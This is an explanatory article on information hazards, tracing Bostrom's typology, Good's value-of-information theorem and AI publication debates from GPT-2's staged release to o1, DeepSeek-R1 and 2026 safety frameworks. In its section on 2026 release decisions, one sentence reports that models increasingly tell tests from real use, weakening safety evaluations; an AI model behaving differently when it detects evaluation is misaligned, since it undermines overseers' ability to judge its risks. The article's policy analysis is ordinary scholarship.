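# Information hazards and their types, applied to AI research

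## What an information hazard is and how true information can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the types in *Information Hazards* (2011), with examples ranging from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to the score of a football match that someone plans to watch later. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since used the idea to debate which of their findings to publish.

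Suppose a team at an AI company finds a way to train models at half the usual cost. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written out by a programmer. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. This takes compute, the computing power that a developer has to buy or rent. In 2025, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If training cost half as much, the company could use the savings to train a second model of the same size.

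If the team publishes, university groups that could not afford such work can start doing it, and so can safety researchers. The same paper would also help a company that skips safety testing, or a government that wants better tools for watching its citizens. The technique is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Publication also cannot be undone. Conjecture, an AI safety company that released its internal secrecy policy in July 2022, told its staff to assume that anything they published would stay public permanently. The policy listed a new technique for training networks faster as a presumptive "infohazard", the usual short form of "information hazard".

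### What the definition covers

Bostrom restricts the concept to true information. False information also does a lot of harm, as when someone wrongly tells patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but that is unsurprising and he sets it aside. A fraudulent paper about cheap training would fall outside the definition, even if it led a rival to waste money.

He also excludes commands. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" transmits information of a sort, but people die because he gave an order, not because anyone learned a fact.

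An information hazard is a risk that comes from information spreading, and it is enough that the information might spread. The team's technique is already a hazard while it sits in a private notebook if a colleague might leak it. The research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a 2020 explainer that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can also be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard" when no one can name a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise the term "information hazard" would cover all of biology.

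An information hazard is always a hazard to someone in particular. Bostrom's example is a criminal on the run. When the police learn where he is, they can arrest him. If the arrest is a good thing, most people would not call the tip-off a risk, but it is a risk to the fugitive. Similarly, the cheaper training method lowers everyone's costs, which hurts a large company whose main advantage is its budget and helps a start-up. Whether the public gains or loses is harder to determine, and the effect on either company doesn't settle it. Calling something an information hazard is therefore incomplete without saying who could be hurt.

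The label also does not imply that information is harmful on balance or should be kept secret. Bostrom says he is not weighing the harms of information against its benefits, and his catalogue includes things that almost everyone favours. Medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality count, for example, because they can contribute to overpopulation. In many cases, he thinks, the best response to a hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist. Calling the team's technique an information hazard therefore raises the question of whether to publish it but does not settle it.

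### Why harm from the truth is puzzling

There is a respectable argument that true information should never hurt, at least on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out its best-known version, which I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967. (Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each got to something similar earlier.)

Good considers one person choosing between acts. She assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and revises them correctly when evidence arrives. She picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are for her, weighted by their probabilities. Good proves that if she can make a free observation before choosing, the expected utility of looking first is at least as high as that of choosing straight away.

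In 1931, the Polish logician Hosiasson wrote about a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. The trip is profitable only in fine weather. In an example with invented numbers, the trip earns 100 if the day is fine and loses 60 if it rains, staying at home earns nothing, and the chance of fine weather is 50%. Without a forecast, travelling has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20, so she goes. With a perfect forecast, she goes only on fine days, which raises the expected value to 50.

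A forecast that is right 80% of the time still helps. When it predicts fine weather, the trip is worth 80 − 12 = 68. When it predicts rain, the trip is worth 20 − 48 = −28, so she stays at home. The two predictions are equally likely, so her average is 34. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the trip is worth 36 after a forecast of fine weather and 4 after a forecast of rain. She goes either way, and her average is 20, the same as with no forecast, so the information is worthless to her but not harmful.

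The proof rests on a single inequality. Let f(j, k) stand for the expected payoff of act j in the cases where the evidence comes out as k, weighted by how probable those cases are. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side describes someone who picks the best act for each possible result, while the right side describes someone who must choose one act for all of them. The first person cannot do worse, because she can always choose the second person's act whatever the result.

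This claim is about the average outcome expected in advance. On one Sunday in ten, the 80% forecast keeps the photographer at home in sunshine, and she would have done better without it. Such bad luck does not make the forecast harmful on average. If information hazards are more than bad luck, some condition of the theorem must fail. The theorem assumes a single decision-maker who reasons perfectly and whose observation changes her beliefs but nothing else that matters to her.

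### When other people learn it too

True information can harm the person who learns it because other people respond to what that person knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) observes that in games where it pays to move first, the second mover does worse for having seen the first move. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who plays blindfolded. The opponent knows that the game theorist can no longer judge when to swerve, and would rather lose than crash, so the opponent gives way. If the game theorist takes the blindfold off, he learns how far apart the cars are but loses the game.

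Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this effect is not limited to chicken. Apart from special cases, every game can have a negative marginal value of information, unless one restricts beforehand which changes to the game are allowed. This does not show that a typical piece of news hurts a typical player. Keeping the content secret does not fully protect a player either. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) treats it as well known that even private information can have negative value in strategic settings. It can be enough that the other players know he has the information, even if they don't learn what it is.

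*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an example from economics that involves no contest. It models a community whose members hold claims to corn that pay out differently depending on which of two states of the world occurs. Each person starts with an expected utility of 9.54. If one person privately learns which state is coming and can trade at the old prices, his expected utility rises to 10.21. If everybody learns it together, prices adjust immediately, everyone ends up holding what they held before, and expected utility stays at 9.54, so the information is worthless to the community.

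Information can also leave people worse off when, unlike in that example, they own different things and the announcement comes before they have had a chance to trade. Hirshleifer shows that people who dislike risk would then pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet.

A two-person insurance pool illustrates the mechanism. Ann and Ben have 200 each. One of them will lose 100 next month, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. They agree to split the loss, so both are certain to end up with 150. Without the agreement, each would have an equal chance of ending up with 200 or 100. The average is still 150, but someone who dislikes risk would value the gamble at less than that. With logarithmic utility, which Hirshleifer also uses in his example, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 141.4 (the square root of 200 × 100).

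Now suppose that someone announces, before Ann and Ben have signed anything, that Ben will be the loser. Ben still wants to pool, but Ann no longer has a reason to, so there is no deal. Before the announcement, when neither knew who would be named, the prospect of hearing it turned a sure 150 for each of them back into a gamble worth 141.4, so each would have paid up to about 8.6 to prevent it. The announcement was true, it cost nothing, and neither of them made a mistake. Good's theorem does not apply because the announcement not only informed their choices but also removed an option that depended on neither of them knowing who would lose.

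The announcement would have done no harm if they had signed first. Hirshleifer adds that the conclusion changes once people can use the information to produce something. Suppose a month's warning lets the unlucky one rescue some of the property. In the example above, the warning breaks even when it saves 12.5 of the 100, because the gamble is then between 200 and 112.5, which is worth exactly 150. If it saves more than that, both would want the announcement, whether or not they could pool. A lot of real information is useful enough to meet this condition, which is one reason to be wary of moving from "this could do harm" to "better not to know".

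Each developer who learns the team's cheap training method benefits from it. Any harm would come from what all the readers do with the method, and Good's theorem doesn't cover that because it applies only to a single person's decisions.

### Poor reasoning and valuable ignorance

Real people also fall short of Good's ideal reasoner. Bostrom cites an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate. The number on the wheel was true information, but it made their judgement worse because they didn't ignore it, as an ideal reasoner would have.

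True information can also do harm when it combines with a false belief. In another of Bostrom's examples, Bob is convinced that a certain scripture is right about everything, but he does not yet know that it tells readers to drink sea water. If someone accurately tells him what it says, he will make himself ill. Too much information can also do harm when people have limited time to search it. Defence lawyers have buried incriminating documents in so much archive material that the prosecution could not find them before the trial.

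Some goods also depend on ignorance. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news all day so that he could watch a recorded football match in suspense, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, could never resist dropping hints. The knowledge itself spoiled the evening without leading the father into a bad decision, so the observation was not free in the sense that the theorem requires. Ignorance has a more practical use in drug trials, where researchers keep themselves and their patients from knowing who received the placebo because knowing would bias the results.

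### Two meanings of "infohazard"

Bostrom's definition covers both a football score and a bomb design, and this has caused some confusion in everyday use. "Infohazard" can mean information that harms the person who hears it, or information that endangers many people if it spreads. Conjecture noted both uses, called the word "underspecified", and said that its own policy concerned only findings that speed up the development of highly capable AI, which fall under the second meaning.

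In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, published two weeks before that policy, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) proposed keeping the word for the first meaning alone. He asks the reader to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it does the average person no harm, and he might even profit by selling it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew it than that everybody did. A spoiler is the reverse case, since the hearer himself might pay a penny to avoid it. Yudkowsky settled on a new word, "exfohazard", for information that is harmless to the person who holds it but dangerous if it spreads to others.

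The term "exfohazard" has had mixed success. One later reviewer of the post had never heard anyone use it and thought that biodefence researchers, who already used "infohazard" in the broad sense, should keep their word. Another reported using "exfohazard" a lot. Convergence Analysis had already warned against treating harm to the knower as the whole concept rather than a part of it. The distinction is useful whatever the vocabulary, because the two kinds of hazard call for different precautions. Someone can protect a friend from a spoiler by asking whether he wants to hear it. Asking doesn't help with an exfohazard such as the half-price training method, because understanding the method does not harm an engineer, who will usually agree to hear about it.

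Bostrom instead classifies hazards in two other ways, and each hazard has a place in both classifications.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| By transfer mode | The form in which the information passes from one party to another | Data, idea, attention, template, signaling, evocation |
| By effect | The kind of harm that follows | Adversarial risks; risks to social organisation and markets; risks of irrationality and error; risks to valuable states and activities; risks from information technology systems; risks from development |

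The team creates a data hazard if it releases its working code, and an idea hazard if it accidentally reveals only the general principle. Either disclosure could strengthen a particular rival (an adversarial risk) or make powerful models easier for everyone to build (a risk from development).

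## How the concept began and entered AI research policy

Bostrom had written nearly all of his catalogue of information hazards by 2009. His draft from that year, numbered 1.11, opens with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* published the paper in 2011. The text had hardly changed, but the epigraph was gone and the table of hazard types had moved from the end to near the beginning.

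Bostrom was reacting to what he called a "commonly held presumption in favor of knowledge". Hardly anyone argues openly for ignorance. Even a creationist who wants evolution out of the classroom can agree that schools should teach the truth, because he thinks evolution is false. Bostrom thought this presumption led people to neglect some of the ways truth does harm, and he hoped a vocabulary for them would make them easier to notice.

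AI research has a small place in Bostrom's catalogue, mainly as a development hazard, the risk that progress in a field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences. His main example is physics. He thought physicists before the Second World War could perhaps be excused for working as though nothing very bad could come of their research, but that scientists who know it led to nuclear weapons have less excuse. He lists AI among the fields that might produce something as dangerous.

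Others had already drawn practical conclusions from such worries. In a footnote, Bostrom cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in *Wired* in 2000 that researchers should give up certain lines of work in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He also cites an opposing view from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz believed that a country that was open in peacetime would end up militarily stronger, even if its rivals were not open.

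Bostrom left policy to a companion paper that he hoped to write, and only sketched two possible responses without choosing between them. Universities could stop assuming that all knowledge deserves promotion, and let outsiders help decide which fields to hold back, since scholars are biased towards their own. Or they could keep an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. He suggested that the best reason for the second response might itself be an information hazard: if researchers allow themselves convenient exceptions, the norm of truthful reporting may not survive.

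### Openness, misuse and the OpenAI Charter

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom turned to the question of what AI developers should publish. The paper began as a technical report and appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in May 2017. Bostrom worried most about a close race between developers. If an advanced system works but needs another six months of work to make it controllable, a developer with a long lead can stop and do that work. If its rivals have the same algorithms and code, they will be close behind, and the developer that stops may lose its lead to a less careful one.

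Openness might also speed up AI development as a whole, which is an acceleration hazard. Bostrom gave this less weight because he did not expect a little more openness to change the pace much.

He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, and he wanted developers to share their safety techniques and let outsiders work on safety. He saw a case for withholding science and code, but mostly in the last stages of development, because anything released early would have spread by then anyway. He also saw a problem with starting open and closing later. A developer that keeps the right to close cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

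In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues (2018) addressed a different danger in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the misuse hazard, which is the risk that someone uses a finding to do deliberate harm. They considered threats such as forged video and automated phishing, in which a program writes deceptive messages tailored to each target, but left out wider effects such as unemployment. They recommended that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and that they contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.

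Brundage and colleagues only asked whether researchers should withhold or delay publishing some findings for security reasons. Computer security offered a precedent, since people who find a flaw in important software often give its developers time to fix it before they publish. The report listed several arrangements to study, including risk assessment before publication, sharing results only within a trusted group, and "central access", in which customers use a system on the provider's computers without receiving the system itself. Brundage and colleagues also warned companies not to cite misuse as a reason for reducing openness when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors, and asked anyone who did reduce openness to publicly explain why.

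OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, made a prediction about its own conduct in its Charter of April 2018. OpenAI still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. This was a change of tone for an organisation whose co-founder Elon Musk had said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to put AI in as many hands as possible. The Charter mentions both a late race without time for precautions and uses of AI that harm humanity, but it does not connect either to particular kinds of finding. It also made no request of researchers elsewhere. (That November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, stopped publishing most of its results by default, as Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research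 group goes radio silent*.)

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI acted on the Charter's prediction on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

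In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model's weights, training code and dataset. It released a technical paper, a model about a twelfth of the size and the code for generating text with that smaller model. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI published the idea but withheld most of the data.

OpenAI said it withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news articles, spam or messages that impersonate someone. It called the decision an experiment, did not claim to be sure it was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It reasoned that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first, and give everyone else time to discuss what such systems might lead to.

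| 2019 | Largest model open to the public | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models, to selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

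*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the episode, describes all this as one staged release that began in February. The February announcement contained no schedule for staged releases, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May and adopted the plan to release larger and larger versions.

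Four outside institutions studied the models in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing the text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious. It still released the next model, noting that it had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

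By November, Cornell researchers had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version was already public, and OpenAI cited the fact that the full model scored just 0.19 points higher as a reason to release it.

Other findings were less comforting. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

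OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do so. The talk had declined by mid-May. They attributed it to media coverage of the February announcement, so the caution meant to keep the model from such people had probably helped draw their attention to it.

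This evidence is weak. The team acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. Nine months with little apparent misuse also don't show that the delay worked. The warning may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately. By November, other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI finished its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

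### What critics and defenders argued

Many academic researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. In reactions Packt Hub collected from the first two days, machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear, hyping work that other groups were also doing, and making that work harder to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the work good but wrote that withholding the model artificially inflated that impression and prevented anyone from replicating the result.

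In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) argued that critics who saw nothing new in GPT-2 had missed something. He had helped develop some of the methods behind it and had warned about misuse for some time, but few people took the warnings seriously until OpenAI showed what such a model could do. He wrote that the hard part in technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all. On that view, the February announcement revealed a good deal even without the weights.

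He also worked out what withholding them would achieve. Training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Renting them would cost around $50,000, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. So the decision would delay a copy by at least a couple of months, which he welcomed. But the most serious threat he could think of was a disinformation campaign run by a foreign government, and a government can easily find $100,000. Small organisations that might build defences would have trouble finding that much. He ended undecided, since both releasing and withholding "sound like bad outcomes to me".

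Defenders put more weight on the precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered the objection that society had coped with earlier tools for fakery, such as Photoshop, by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The essay also argued that progress in AI would not be sustainable unless developers got used to considering misuse before release.

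Howard's objection is hard to answer for well-funded attackers but weaker for casual ones, who would not have spent $100,000 on spam. The precedent argument does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous, which makes it more robust but also hard to test. To gather the missing evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) proposed in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* that laboratories and conferences try different publication processes and report the results.

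The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took a similar step-by-step approach to releasing GROVER, a model that writes fake news. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, and describes a case in which it failed. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

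### General guidance for researchers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, had worked with OpenAI on publication norms since 2019. The Partnership's 2021 paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations. By then the hazard had broadened well beyond misuse to what the paper calls "downstream consequences", a term that covers accidents, unintended effects and harm to society as a whole as well as malicious use.

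The Partnership on AI recommended that researchers discuss the potential consequences of their work in every paper and report their motivation and the amount of compute they used. It advised research leaders to review consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identified harmful ones. It also asked conferences to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for assessing risk. Most of these recommendations call for more disclosure, even though they grew out of OpenAI's decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Partnership also warned that its advice could create a false sense of security and make inquiry less open.

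### How release decisions are made in 2026

The question GPT-2 raised no longer arises in its original form. Leading companies usually sell access to a model and keep the weights, much as in the central-access arrangement of 2018. They now have to decide whether a model is safe enough to offer, and with what safeguards.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. The tests have also become less reliable because models can more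 often distinguish a test from real use.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the leadership. A committee of the board can delay a major release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) questioned this arrangement in September, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Bostrom described a similar danger in 2016, though in his account the pressure came from shared code rather than rival products.

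OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 to succeed its Charter. In them, it expects periods when it will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this as restricting access to OpenAI's models.

Some developers still release model weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement to consider the marginal risk of such releases, meaning how much they add to what people could already do with closed models or other technology. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2019 when it compared its full model with the one already in circulation.

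### From a catalogue to a reason for withholding

Bostrom's label "information hazard" did not imply any particular response, and often the right one was to do nothing. By 2022, Conjecture's secrecy policy was using "infohazard" for something that staff should presume to be secret. Official language has moved in the same direction. In a passage on chemical and biological testing, Bengio and colleagues define information hazards as information that may be harmful to share. This makes the hazard the information itself, whereas Bostrom meant the risk that arises from it. It also makes cases like the football score and the blindfolded driver easy to overlook, because the harm there comes from what a person learns.

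*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further by making the term a formal ground for withholding. Under its proposed rules, alignment researchers would normally have to disclose their materials but could claim a "documented infohazard exception". A committee would decide each case, and the publication would name its members. They would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. This process is meant to stop the exception from becoming "a cover for selective opacity".

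*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes taking the decision to publish away from researchers. High-risk organisations would submit their results to an official authority, which would check before publication that the work was not restricted research, possibly using automated classifiers. One precedent is the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block the publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

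OpenAI uses different vocabulary for its release process. In 2025 it described its advisory group's work in terms of "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies". Those terms suit decisions about products, which a company can monitor and change after launch, unlike a published finding. People still use "infohazard", mainly in arguments about findings.

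## Specific data and general ideas: architectures and training techniques

Bostrom defines a data hazard as a risk from spreading specific data, such as the genome of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard is a risk from spreading a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.

The idea of using fission to make a bomb can be stated in one sentence, but it omits nearly all the details needed to build one. Bostrom thinks it may still be enough for a "suitably prepared developer", who can figure out those details. The size of an idea hazard therefore depends on who hears the idea. A country with physicists and uranium can do far more with the fission idea than someone who has neither.

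Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million and will be worth $50 million if it works. A developer who gives it a 10% chance of working expects to lose $5 million on average and doesn't start. Then a rival publicly succeeds, and the developer raises the estimate to 60%. The project now has an expected profit of $20 million, even though the rival revealed no technical details.

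### What a reader gains from different AI results

An architecture is the arrangement of calculations that a model performs on its input. Google researchers introduced the best-known one, the transformer, in a 2017 paper. Earlier language models called LSTMs read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, while a transformer compares the words of a passage with each other directly. The paper gave readers a complete design that they could try with little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The Google researchers ran them on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100, a later AI chip.

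Readers still had to work out how big to make a transformer and how much text to train it on. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put too little of a growing compute budget into text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022, finding that developers should increase the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion. Compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

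This rule, called Chinchilla scaling, is a training technique that anyone can repeat from memory. Barnett estimates that finding it took about 10²³ operations, some 2,600 times as many as the transformer paper needed. A reader can use the result without repeating that work, but still has to collect the text and check the best ratio for it.

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how much each step may change the weights. A list of them is clearly specific data, and it is useless without the method it belongs to. The later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. One method, PPO, did considerably worse than the other when a setting called λ had its usual value of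 0.95, but nearly caught up when λ was 1.0. A reader who knows this doesn't have to search for the better value, and may avoid wrongly giving up on PPO. Other settings may still need adjusting for a model of a different size.

A curated dataset lets people benefit from its makers' choices without understanding them. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1, and another copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, the first copy scored 72.6% and the second 47.0%. To reproduce the first result, someone who had the examples would need only a base model (one trained on general text and not trained further) and a fairly routine training run. Not every dataset helps this much, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which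 most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency.

An announcement that a method works, with no details, makes readers think success is more likely, but they still have to work out the method themselves. Real announcements usually reveal more, since a company that wants credit for a result tends to say something about where it came from.

### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

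OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Its graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training, and as the model spent more time on each problem.

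OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the scoring method or the data. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the raw chains from users, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the chains for signs of manipulation.

This gave a rival much more than a bare demonstration that the result was possible. The rival also learned which family of methods had produced it and that further spending would probably bring further gains. The last point may matter most to a company deciding how many chips to commit.

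Outsiders tried to work out how OpenAI had built o1. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* was based on the wording of the announcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that such examples were not necessary. It trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program scored each one by fixed rules, for example by checking a mathematical result against the known solution or running code on test cases. The program also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the right format.

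DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If answer *i* receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, and the one correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the method needs questions the model can solve some of the time.

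R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help prepare the 800,000 examples, retrained the base model on them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

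| | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 score, one attempt per problem | 74% | 79.8% |
| General method | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought | The same, with each training stage described |
| Algorithm | Not given | GRPO, with its formula |
| Source of rewards | Not given | Fixed rules for reasoning tasks; other models' judgements for general ones |
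| Training settings | Not given | Key settings left as symbols |
| Training data | Not given | Described, with approximate numbers of examples |
| Failed approaches | Not given | Two, with reasons |
| Weights | Withheld | Released |

The two failed approaches were scoring each reasoning step separately and searching through possible solutions as a chess program does. DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove either approach hopeless. Even so, a reader with a limited budget would probably try something else first.

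### Did o1 lead to R1?

DeepSeek's paper credits OpenAI's o1 series with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and it observes that none of several other published approaches had matched o1's general reasoning. It also compares its results with o1's throughout. This suggests that o1 gave DeepSeek a target, and probably some confidence that it could reach it.

The announcement is much less likely to have supplied the method, most of which it did not include. DeepSeek had its own research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, with papers from 2023 and 2024, and had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 appeared.

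The papers cannot show whether DeepSeek would have been slower without o1. The two publications are only four months apart, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives no start date for the project. DeepSeek later reported that the final training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1 on 512 chips, less than two weeks in all. The project could therefore have started after o1 was announced, but it could also have been well under way by then. Researchers may also have learned things informally that neither company published.

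DeepSeek's own disclosure is easier to assess because it left much less for others to discover. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, included training settings missing from the first paper. It also reduced the approach to three ingredients: hard reasoning questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the training at $294,000, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the base model, and a developer without a strong one gets less from the method. DeepSeek concluded from its own test on a 32-billion-parameter model that smaller models trained this way need enormous compute and may still do worse than models trained on a stronger model's answers.

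### Who can use a published technique

Barnett studied how much compute researchers needed to develop new techniques. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training of two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper behind an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. Most people don't own that many, but many university groups could obtain them, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

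These figures describe the compute needed to develop a technique, not to use it. They matter for secrecy because many other groups could discover a technique that needs only eight chips. Withholding it may then bring only a short counterfactual delay, the time by which secrecy postpones a finding. The delay could be longer for newer work. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total used rose about 2.5-fold per year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will need hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s.

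Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, so the original researchers probably spent more. A reader of the finished paper can skip those failures, so publication may help them more than the estimates suggest. The totals also leave out later tests at larger scale, which matter because many ideas that work in small experiments work less well in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues examined how the benefit of a technique changes with scale. They measured this benefit by the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C). The training method in the opening example halves the compute needed, so it has a gain of 2. That gain may or may not be the same for a developer using a thousand times as much compute.

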